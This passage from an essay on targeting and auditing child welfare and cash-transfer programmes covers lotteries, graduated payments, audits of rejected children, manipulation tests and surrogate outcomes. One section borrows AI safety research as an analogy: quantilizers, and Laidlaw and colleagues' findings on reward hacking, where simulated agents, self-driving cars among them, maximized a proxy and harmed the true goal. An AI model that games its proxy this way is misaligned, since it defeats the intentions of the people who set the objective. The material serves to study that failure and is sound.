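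Some rules do well under several objectives. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) used household surveys from 34 countries to design cash payments that would close as much of the poverty gap as possible. Those payments raised average log consumption by only 1% less than payments designed for that purpose. They also reduced the poverty rate at no greater cost than payments designed to do that. A ministry choosing among these three goals could therefore target the poverty gap and lose very little on the other two. All three depend on household consumption, though, so their agreement doesn't show whether the payments would improve survival or learning.

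### Drawing at random from the top

A quantilizer is an AI system that optimizes its proxy less strongly. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The system starts with a baseline, such as the actions a person might ordinarily take and how likely each one is. It ranks those actions by the proxy and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%.

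A quantilizer can choose at random from the top 10% of baseline actions, ranked by proxy score. No action is then more than ten times as likely as it was under the baseline, so the expected harm is at most ten times the baseline's, whatever the harm is. Suppose one ordinary action in 10,000 would be disastrous and has the highest proxy score. A system that maximizes the proxy will always take it, while this quantilizer will take it at most once in 1,000 decisions on average.

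For a children's programme, the same idea means giving out places by lottery among households with high scores. In the earlier example, clerical faults gave 50 out of 10,000 households the highest possible score. Among the other households, the correlation between score and need was 0.6. The table shows the results for a programme with 50 places.

| Draw 50 households from | Mean need without the faults | Mean need with the faults |
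|---|---|---|
| The top 50 | 1.74 | 0 |
| The top 100 | 1.60 | 0.87 |
| The top 500 | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| The top 1,000 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

In the top 1,000, 5% of the records are faulty, ten times their share of all households. The lottery protects the programme from its worst records, but if there are no faults, it gives up about 40% of the benefit of selecting strictly. A programme that can visit the top 50 households and remove the faulty records should do that instead of using a lottery.

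The guarantee also depends on the quality of the baseline. A draw from Pakistan's registry, for example, would still leave out everyone who isn't in it. MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they make repeated decisions. If a harm requires two unusual choices and each becomes ten times as likely, the combination can become 100 times as likely.

### Staying close to what already works

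In Laidlaw and colleagues' account, designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the goal under ordinary behaviour. Average speed, for example, is a reasonable proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. But simulated self-driving cars that maximized average speed blocked the on-ramps to a motorway, so traffic already on it flowed freely while other drivers waited indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when optimizing such a proxy gives a worse result than the ordinary behaviour did.

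They prove that

gain in the goal ≥ (gain in the proxy − √((1 − r²) × D)) ÷ r,

with both gains in standard deviations. Here r is the correlation under ordinary behaviour, and D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new behaviour takes the system from the situations it ordinarily meets. The further it goes, the less the correlation guarantees.

The formula also applies to selecting households, if the baseline is a lottery among all of them. D is then 1/p − 1, where p is the share selected. The table assumes normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9, which is much higher than most programmes can realistically expect.

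| Share selected | Mean need if need is also normal | Mean need that the formula guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.26 | 0.59 |
| 5% | 1.86 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 2.40 | −1.86 |

At a 1% cut-off, the correlation alone can't rule out a result far worse than a lottery. With a correlation of 0.6, the formula doesn't guarantee an improvement over a lottery at any cut-off. A score with that correlation may still work well, as it does when need and score are both normally distributed.

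Laidlaw and colleagues tested a training method that rewards the proxy but penalises moving away from ordinary behaviour. The table shows scores on the true goal, where higher is better.

| Task | Ordinary behaviour | Proxy alone | Proxy with the penalty | True goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
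| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

The penalty turned large losses into gains, although in the pandemic simulation the gain was a small part of what was possible. These results are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify only because they could compute the true goal, and a programme for children can't do that. The theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement either. A strong enough penalty leaves the existing programme unchanged, which is a poor result if that programme already misses most of the children in need.

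In the insulin task, penalising unusual glucose levels worked, but penalising unusual doses failed to improve on ordinary behaviour. A controller that gives slightly too little insulin each time looks almost normal dose by dose, yet the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a ministry that changes its formula should compare the whole list of children it would now help with the previous list, because small changes to many weights could remove most of the children in one district.

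### Lotteries near the cut-off and payments that taper

A programme could limit the lottery to children whose scores are near the cut-off, admitting those clearly on one side and refusing those clearly on the other. Near the cut-off, small differences in score are weak evidence of which child is needier. If the correlation between scores and need is 0.6, and two children's scores differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, there is a 46% chance that the child who looks better off is the needier one.

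A lottery also makes small changes to a score less valuable. Under Pakistan's usual cut-off of 32, a family that lowers its score from 33 to 32 gains the whole payment. If a family's chance of selection instead fell steadily from 100% at a score of 27 to zero at 37, one point would be worth a tenth of the payment on average. But an official who can take 20 points off a score would have as much to gain as before, so a lottery would have done little about the worst fraud in Colombia.

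*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) gives a moral argument for lotteries, based on the work of philosopher John Broome. If several people have a claim to something and not all of them can have it, a lottery respects each claim by giving everyone a chance. The paper also points out that if decision-makers always choose the same people, they never learn how others would have done. A family that loses may still find the draw arbitrary, but a cut-off is almost as arbitrary when a clerk's miscount can decide the outcome.

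Cash is easier to divide than a place in a clinic, so a cash programme can reduce payments gradually as scores rise. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2025) shows how much this can matter. Suppose the formula puts one family $100 below the poverty line and another $40 below it, and the budget is $60. If officials treat these predictions as exact, they will give the first family all $60, which brings both to $40 below the line. But large predicted gaps are partly error. If shrinking both predictions towards an average gap of $50 gives best estimates of $75 and $45, officials would equalize the remaining gaps by giving the families $45 and $15.

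Shrinking the estimates can help more people even if the ranking of families stays the same, because it changes how much each family gets. In simulations for nine African countries with the same budget, Yamin's method reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as treating the predictions as exact. It achieved 24.5% of the improvement possible with perfect information, compared with 14.6% for the usual rule. The usual rule with a more sophisticated prediction model achieved 20.7%, so in these simulations a better payment rule helped more than a better model.

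Yamin's main measure of success penalises payments that lift someone above the poverty line, so it favours small payments. But when he dropped that penalty, the results were nearly the same in seven of the nine countries. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* also finds a large advantage for graduated payments. Cutting extreme poverty to 1% would cost 39% more if every selected household were paid the same amount. Graduated payments are harder to explain, though, and a mother may not be able to tell whether hers is correct.

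### Better predictions or more places

A programme with some extra money can improve its predictions or help more children. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) introduced a way to compare the two, the prediction-access ratio:

ratio = value of slightly more places ÷ value of slightly better prediction.

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) examines programmes that want to find the people in greatest need. Suppose a programme counts the neediest 200 of 1,000 children as in need, and that score and need are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6. The score then explains 36% of the variation in need.

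| Places | Extra children in need reached with ten more places | Extra children in need reached if the score explains 37% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 | 0.4 | 14 |
| 200 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 3 |

A very small programme usually shouldn't spend its next grant on a better algorithm. With 50 places, adding ten more is the better investment unless it costs over 14 times as much as improving the score. With 200 places, the threshold is about three times.

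*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* examines a similar question using survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households. Many countries have poverty data on only a fraction of their households, so the alternative to adding places is surveying more households. A survey costs $13 per household and the yearly payment is $100, both adjusted for local prices. The study starts from a programme that has surveyed 20% of households and pays 5%.

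If the aim is to reach as many poor households as possible, that programme already divides its money about right between payments and surveys. Paying one more household does much more good than surveying one more, but costs about eight times as much. As the budget grows, the programme should expand both together.

The answer changes if the aim is to raise welfare and the poorest count for more. The study uses a welfare function in which an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a household with half the consumption. Which poor households get the money then matters a great deal, and much of the early budget should go to surveys. The families, costs and data are the same in both cases, so the advice differs only because of a value judgement.

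The study also varied the size of the payment. With the share of surveyed households fixed at 20%, as the budget grew, the best plan switched suddenly from giving a few households large payments to giving many households smaller ones. The switch disappeared when the planner could also pay for more surveys. These results come from simulations that count households, so a programme for children would have to repeat the simulations with a measure of how the children are doing.

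### Paying for every child

A programme can also help everyone in a group instead of ranking families. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) compares the two approaches mathematically and finds that helping whole groups is more efficient when budgets are small, data is expensive, most people are badly off, groups differ a lot and individual need is hard to predict. Several of these conditions hold in poor countries. The model assumes that everyone below a certain level of welfare gains the same amount from help, so it gives no priority to the poorest or to the children who would benefit most.

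One way to define the group is by age. Where families have birth records, a child's age is easy to check and hard to change, and an age rule can reach the many undernourished children who live outside the poorest households. In the Haitian trial, an age rule led to less malnutrition than waiting until children were underweight. Universal payments also avoid a problem that Jacobsen and Kohli raise, that a benefit for the poor reveals which families are poor and can expose them to shame or jealousy.

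The obvious objection is that a fixed budget means smaller payments. *Measurement and Interpretation*, part of the World Bank's book on targeting, cites a 2018 study in which 34% of people in Ethiopia were poor but social assistance covered only 8% of the population. In Tanzania, 47% were poor and 13% were covered. When budgets are this tight, payments to better-off families use money that could have gone to poor ones. Once a budget is large enough to cover everyone who is poor, cutting inclusion errors saves money but no longer does much to reduce exclusion.

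*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates that cutting extreme poverty to 1% in the 34 countries it studies would cost $211 billion a year with well-designed selective payments, or about $370 billion if everyone in a country received the same supplement. The difference is greatest where few people are poor. In some of the poorest countries, universal payments would cost little more than selective ones.

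To see how the choice looks for children, suppose a programme has $100,000 a year for 1,000 children under five, of whom 200 are in need. It can use a score to pick 200 children, pay all 400 children under two, or pay everyone. Assume that:

- The score finds 110 of the children in need and costs $13 per child to collect. The other rules have no such cost.
- Need is more common among the youngest, so 120 of the children under two are in need.
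- Each child in need consumes $300 a year and each of the others $900, and families spend the whole payment on the child.

| | Score | Under two | Every child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per child | $435 | $250 | $100 |
| Children in need who are left out | 90 | 80 | 0 |
| Money reaching children in need | $47,850 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Children in need who get at least $200 | 110 | 120 | 0 |
| Total gain in log consumption, all children | 134 | 141 | 142 |
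| Total gain in log consumption, children in need | 99 | 73 | 58 |

The score gets the most money to children in need, the age rule gives a substantial payment to the largest number of them, and only the universal rule leaves nobody out. The three are close on total log consumption, and the score would come first with 148 if the programme could use an existing register at no cost. But well over half of the universal rule's total comes from children who weren't in need. Someone who cares only about the children in need should prefer the score, unless leaving out 90 of them is unacceptable.

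The comparison only works for help that a programme can divide. A fifth of the money still buys some food, but a fifth of a course of therapeutic food won't treat a severely malnourished child. Unless there is enough for everyone, a clinic has to keep choosing whom to treat.

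## Checking whether the children are better off

A programme mostly records how the children it admitted scored on the proxy. A clinic may know how many children passed the recovery threshold, but not how many others it should have treated or whether the children who recovered went on to do well. Finding out requires an audit, which collects information the programme doesn't need for its daily work.

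### Looking among the rejected

Suppose a programme has rejected 50,000 children. Auditors visit 400 of them, picked at random, and assess their need much more carefully than the programme did, for example by measuring what each family consumes and testing each child's development. They find that 40 of the 400, or 10%, are in need. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400), or 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% range is about 7% to 13%. The programme has therefore missed about 5,000 children, with a range of roughly 3,500 to 6,500.

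The precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on how many children the programme rejected. A sample of 400 would give the same range of 7% to 13% if the programme had rejected five million children. With 1,600 visits, the range in the example would narrow to about 4,300 to 5,700 children.

To calculate the exclusion error, the auditors also need to know how many of the admitted children were in need. If 6,000 were, the programme missed 5,000 of the 11,000 children in need, or 45%.

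Missing families can distort the result more than chance does. Suppose the auditors can't find 60 of the 400 families, and 34 of the other 340 children are in need. That is still 10% of the children they saw, but the rate for the whole sample could be from 8.5% to 23.5%. Families who have moved away may well be worse off than those who stayed.

The auditors can also misjudge need. If they class 5% of the children who are not in need as needy, about 19 of their 40 cases are mistakes, and the programme has missed only about 2,600 children. A sample of rejected children also leaves out everyone the programme never assessed, such as the families missing from Pakistan's registry. To include them, auditors have to visit a random sample of homes.

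### Measuring the same children again

A second team can check the programme's measurements by re-measuring a random sample of children within a few days, without seeing the first results. A difference of a few millimetres in one child's arm measurement means little. But if the differences between the two teams' measurements have a standard deviation of 4 mm, the average difference across 200 children has a standard error of 0.28 mm, so an average gap of even 1 mm would be hard to explain by chance. The gap would not show which team was wrong, or whether that team was careless or dishonest. The second team should have nothing to gain from either result, and it should test its scales against a known weight.

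The sample has to include children from the whole range of readings, not just those who qualified. Leroy and Frongillo (2026), in *Time to Stop Focusing on Catch-Up Growth*, explain why with an example of 200 healthy children whom two people measure within minutes of each other. The 20 children who were shortest in the first person's readings will have a greater average height in the second person's. This effect, called regression to the mean, occurs because the lowest readings tend to include measurements that were too low, and the second person is unlikely to repeat those errors. Ranking children by a poverty score selects for errors in the same way.

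An auditor who re-measured only admitted children could therefore accuse honest workers of exaggerating. The same effect makes programmes look more effective than they are if they report how much their thinnest children improved but have no comparison group. Some of those children would have looked better when measured again even without any help.

### Bunching and repeated digits

Auditors can look for some kinds of manipulation without visiting anyone. Children's arms and families' possessions vary fairly smoothly, so the number of honest scores shouldn't jump at the exact value that officials chose as a cut-off. In 2008 the economist Justin McCrary published a test for such jumps. It counts the scores in narrow bands, fits a smooth curve to the counts on each side of the cut-off, and compares the heights of the two curves where they meet it:

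jump = ln(height just above the cut-off) − ln(height just below it).

Suppose 560 families score within one point below the cut-off and 440 within one point above it. Using raw counts instead of fitted curves, the jump is ln(440 ÷ 560) = −0.24. Its standard error is √(1/560 + 1/440) = 0.064, so the jump is nearly four standard errors from zero. Fitted curves are needed because the true numbers may already be rising or falling at the cut-off. For example, more children have arms of 116 mm than of 114 mm, so comparing raw counts would show a jump where there is only a slope.

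Honest rounding can look like cheating. A worker who rounds arm measurements to the nearest 5 mm will record everything from 113 to 117 mm as 115. Since treatment starts below 115 mm, the records will show a cluster of children who just fail to qualify, as if someone were keeping them out. The rounding would still leave the 18-month-old girl whose arm measured 113 mm without treatment. A jump at the cutoff can also appear because workers don't record children who fail to qualify, or because the questions on a poverty form are worth several points each, which makes some totals much more common than others.

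The test can also miss real fraud. If officials take 20 points off high and low scores alike, the false scores may be spread well below the cut-off, with no jump at the cut-off itself. The best protection against both mistakes is to compare the scores with a survey in which nobody gained from a low score, as the researchers who exposed Colombia's falsified scores did.

Digit tests can help detect numbers that people rounded or made up. If workers read a tape to the nearest millimetre, each final digit should appear about 10% of the time, or about 50 times in 500 readings. If 0 and 5 each appear 95 times, chance is an extremely unlikely explanation. But the tape may have been hard to read, or the workers may have been in a hurry, so the extra 0s and 5s are evidence of rough measurement and only weak evidence of fraud. The test will also miss made-up readings if the person inventing them carefully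 varies the last digit.

Repeated values can be more revealing. A healthy toddler usually gains weight every month, so a clinic where dozens of children weigh exactly the same three months running has probably copied old entries. But a sick child may really have stopped growing, and a scale that shows only half-kilograms will often show the same weight again. Identical poverty forms may come from identical government-built houses. Auditors should use these tests to decide where to visit, but they shouldn't add those visits to the random sample, because including places chosen as suspicious will make the whole programme look worse than it is.

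### How quickly a formula goes out of date

A poverty score becomes less accurate over time even if everyone is honest. In *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) measured how fast this happens using surveys from four African countries over ten years. They calculated scores from one round of a survey and compared them with what the same households consumed in later rounds. The exclusion and inclusion errors averaged 42.4% with up-to-date data and rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update.

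Programmes typically go five to eight years between updates. At that rate, errors would reach about 51% after five years and 56% after eight. A formula may also be old before anyone uses it. Brown and colleagues found that a widely used poverty scorecard, with versions for 59 countries, was released one to nine years after the survey, with an average of 3.9 years.

There are two reasons for the decline. A family's recorded answers go out of date when it has a baby or sells its phone. The formula goes out of date when phones become so cheap that owning one no longer indicates much about a family's income. Aiken and colleagues find that old answers do about three times as much damage as an old formula, so a ministry that only refits its formula leaves the larger problem in place. In a longer draft covering six countries, they estimate that revisiting the households in a registry costs around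 $31 million in the median country, while the sample survey needed to refit the formula costs $1.3 million.

An auditor can separate the effects of old answers and an old formula by interviewing a few thousand registered families again and comparing the scores. Suppose the error is 50% with the old answers and old formula, 44% with new answers and the old formula, and 42% with new answers and a new formula. New answers would then account for six of the eight points of improvement, so the ministry should pay for visits to update them.

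The researchers recommend that most programmes update both every one to three years. In their draft, they make an exception for programmes that pay so little that the survey would cost more than the mistakes it prevented. Local evidence also matters because the yearly rise in errors ranged from 0.8 points in Tanzania to 3.9 in Uganda, and earlier studies in Bolivia and Sri Lanka found little decline over one to three years.

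*Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting* (Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere, 2020) found that in Burkina Faso, a proxy means test initially identified poor households 14% more accurately than residents' own choices did. According to *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022), the residents' choices were more accurate after one year, partly because residents considered traits that predicted who would be poor later. Anyone comparing the methods only on the day of the survey would have chosen the proxy means test, although it was less accurate by the time many families got their money.

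*Shooting a Moving Target* points out that even a recently updated score can miss a sudden loss of income. During a drought, auditors would learn more from asking what the children ate yesterday than from the score.

### When a better measurement doesn't mean a better life

So far the audit has checked whether the programme picks the right children and measures them honestly. The programme could pass both checks and still do the children little good. To find out whether it helps, someone has to compare them with similar children who didn't receive it.

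A cut-off can provide that comparison. Families who score 31 and 33 are much alike, but under a cut-off of 32 only one group gets the money, so a difference in how their children do later is probably due to the programme. This works only if nobody has altered scores to move particular families across the cut-off, which McCrary designed his test to check. The comparison shows the effect only for children near the cut-off, and the very poorest may benefit more or less.

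Choosing what to compare is harder. A ministry that wants to know whether a feeding programme helps children learn may not want to wait ten years, so it measures their height after one year. Similarly, medical researchers often can't wait to see how long patients live, so they use a surrogate endpoint, which is an earlier measurement, such as tumour growth, that stands in for the outcome they care about.

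In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a good surrogate, which *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists. For a feeding programme that uses height as a surrogate for learning, they would be:

- The programme affects learning.
- The programme affects height.
- Children's learning is related to their height.
- Among children of the same height, those who were in the programme learn no better or worse than those who weren't.

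The last criterion is the hardest to meet. If the food contains iron that helps children concentrate but doesn't make them taller, children in the programme will learn better than others of the same height, so measuring height will miss part of the benefit. A measure can also meet the criteria for one programme but not for another. Height might be a tolerable measure of a feeding programme's benefits but useless for a programme that teaches parents to play with their children.

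*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for medical trials, describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that researchers can test the last criterion only if they have measured the final outcome, which the proxy was meant to replace. Another is that even when children are assigned to the programme at random, their heights are not, so taller children may learn more because their families are better off.

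### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate marker that is associated with better outcomes and still do harm, which is called the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. Regulators approved it because people with these irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart disease. Later trials found that the drug increased deaths from heart disease.

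The paradox can happen in three ways, and each has a plausible version in a feeding programme:

- The treatment does harm by another route. A clinic feeds more children but takes nurses away from treating pneumonia, so average weight rises and so do deaths.
- Something else explains why the marker and the outcome go together. Heavier children may learn more because their homes are healthier. Adding weight then brings no gain in learning to offset even a small harm from the programme.
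- Different children experience the two effects. Of ten children, eight who were never in danger gain 300 g each, while two sick ones who can't tolerate the food lose 200 g each and one of them dies. The average child has gained 200 g.

I don't know of a feeding programme in which the paradox has occurred, and better nutrition plainly saves lives. A more likely mistake is to overestimate how much children have recovered. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers chose at random which young children would leave Romanian orphanages for foster care. According to *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?*, the fostered children had completely caught up in height by age three and a half. Evaluators who measured only height would have concluded that the children had fully recovered, but their cognitive scores at four and four and a half, though improved, were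 still significantly below those of children who had never lived in an institution.

*Adoption or Placement in Foster Care and Catch-up in Linear Growth*, which pools several studies, also found that cognition recovered less than height. Only one of those studies was randomized, but it's hard to think what besides adoption could explain the large improvements that followed it.

### Judging a feeding programme by height

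Trials of programmes for children still often use height-for-age or stunting as the main outcome, according to *Quantifying child growth effects using height-age instead of height-for-age z-scores*. Apart from the dispute over whether stunting causes harm or only marks it, a practical problem is that a child's z-score can improve while she falls further behind in height. The z-score divides the gap between her height and the healthy median by a standard deviation that increases with age. Suppose the standard deviation is 3.2 cm at age two and 3.8 cm at age three. A girl who is 6.6 cm below the median at two and 7.2 cm below it at three goes from a z-score of −2.1 to −1.9. The programme can count her as having recovered from stunting, although she has fallen another 6 mm behind. Leroy and Frongillo conclude that recovery from stunting isn't a meaningful outcome to study.

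As an alternative, they propose measuring the intended outcomes directly, and refer readers to *Appropriate use of linear growth measures to assess impact of interventions* (Frongillo, Leroy and Lapping, 2019). If diets improve but development doesn't, the ministry at least learns that the food arrived and something else is holding the children back, which height alone wouldn't show.

### Predicting the later outcome from several early ones

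Even a good test of a three-year-old's development is a surrogate for how her life will go. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining several early measurements into one prediction of later outcomes. Researchers need two sets of data. One is a trial of the programme with only early measurements. The other is an older study that followed people long enough to record both early measurements and later outcomes, whether or not those people were in any programme.

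Suppose an older study followed children from age three to ten and found that

predicted reading at ten = 0.10 × height at three + 0.40 × development at three,

with everything in standard deviations. Researchers can then multiply each programme's early effects by these weights.

| Programme | Effect on height | Effect on development | Predicted effect on reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
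| Play | 0 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

A ministry that looked only at height would choose feeding, but play comes out ahead on the index by more than three to one. The index's weights come from data rather than an official's opinion about which measurement matters most.

The prediction is right only under three assumptions. Who gets the programme must be as good as random, which a proper trial ensures. The early measurements must capture the programme's whole effect on the later outcome, as in Prentice's last criterion. And the link between early measurements and later outcomes must be the same in both datasets. This third assumption could easily fail if the older study comes from a city with good schools and the trial from a village without them.

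The second assumption can fail if, for example, staff drill three-year-olds on the exact tasks in the development test, which raises scores without any lasting gain. Using several different tests makes this less likely. But researchers can't check the assumption with these two sets of data, because neither records both who was in the programme and how they did later. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tries to correct for another problem, unmeasured family conditions that affect both early scores and later reading.

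The index has to be tested on trials that ran long enough to measure the long-term effects directly. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in California and found that six quarters of data on work, earnings and benefits were enough to produce estimates close to the effects over nine years. In *Estimating long term treatment effects*, Bernard, Lee and Wang tested it on nine trials in development economics. It underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the early measurements missed some of the programmes' effects. In an earlier paper, Bernard found that long-term effects were harder to predict for programmes that build people's skills than they had been for job training.

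An error of 0.05 would be larger than the predicted effect of feeding in the table. Bernard and his colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound, which seems fair for a programme that looks good, but a lower bound is a poor reason to close a programme that looks useless. They also found some evidence that the bias is smaller for simple programmes, so a ministry that ranks programmes by the index may favour a food parcel over a combination of food, play and health visits. For now, I would use the index to decide which programmes to expand, and keep following some of the children to check its predictions.

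### Deciding in advance what would change the programme

An audit is of little use if officials can explain away whatever it finds. Before it starts, they should write down which results will lead to which changes. A feeding programme might agree to these:

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| More than 5% of rejected children are in need, even at the low end of the range | Clinics widen the admission rule within three months |
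| A second team's arm readings differ from a district's by 2 mm or more on average | The district retrains its staff, and another team re-measures the children they turned away |
| Nobody has updated a family's answers for three years | The family keeps its payment until someone visits |
| After two years, children's development is no better than in a comparison group | The ministry stops expanding the programme and tests a different one alongside it |

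In the example at the start, the range was 7% to 13%, so the first rule would apply. If officials had instead set the limit at 8%, they could have argued that the estimate of 10% was over it but the low end of the range wasn't, so the rule has to specify which number counts.

Frequent checks need stricter limits for raising an alarm. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a programme with nothing wrong has a 46% chance of at least one alarm in a year. Officials who have seen a few false alarms may ignore a real one.

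Closing a feeding programme because it misses too many children would make things worse for the children it does reach. The programme should stop using the faulty rule to turn children away and keep feeding those it already reaches. Similarly, if a check on benefit claims flags too many eligible families, the agency should stop withholding payments because of that check and continue paying benefits.

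An audit of 400 children doesn't help the thousands of missed children who weren't in the sample, so families need a way to appeal. Appeals should be free. A nurse or teacher should be able to appeal on a parent's behalf, because the families most likely to lose out may not know that they can. Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear the case. Families who already receive a benefit should keep it until the appeal is decided.

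The grounds for appeal are harder to settle. If parents can only correct mistakes on the form, a hungry family with an accurate score of 40 has no case. If they can also appeal because they are poor, the programme may receive more valid appeals than it can grant. It could reserve some places for appeals and publish how many it refuses for lack of money. It would still need the random sample, because the number of successful appeals depends on who heard about the process and had time to use it.

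### Can officials game the audit too?

Once an audit can force a ministry to change its programme, the audit result becomes a target as well. Some American states, for example, skewed the reviews that determined their food-benefit error rates. Hiring more auditors to check the first ones doesn't solve the problem, because their results become a target too.

But some measures are much harder to game than others. Suppose an official wants to hide the 5,000 missed children from auditors who will visit 400 of the 50,000 rejected. If he knows which 400 they will visit, he only has to find and help the 40 or so missed children among them. If the auditors draw the sample at the last minute, he has to help most of the 5,000 to get the same result, and helping those children is the programme's purpose. He could still try to bribe or pressure the auditors, so their pay and next contract shouldn't depend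 on his ministry.

Nobody should earn a bonus or lose a job because of the audit result in one clinic. A nurse who expects punishment for every missed child has a reason to steer auditors away from the worst homes, and a small sample is weak evidence about any one nurse. The results should instead determine what happens to the rule, as in the table above. This puts somewhat less pressure on lazy or dishonest staff, but managers should still investigate clear evidence of fraud separately.

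Even honest officials can overstate a rule's success if they report the same audit results they used to choose it. Suppose a ministry tries ten admission rules, each of which leaves 10% of rejected children in need, and tests each on its own sample of 400. By luck alone, the rule with the best result will show a rate of about 7.7%. If the ministry adopts that rule and reports the 7.7%, it will make the rule look better than it is. The ministry needs to draw a new sample after it has chosen.
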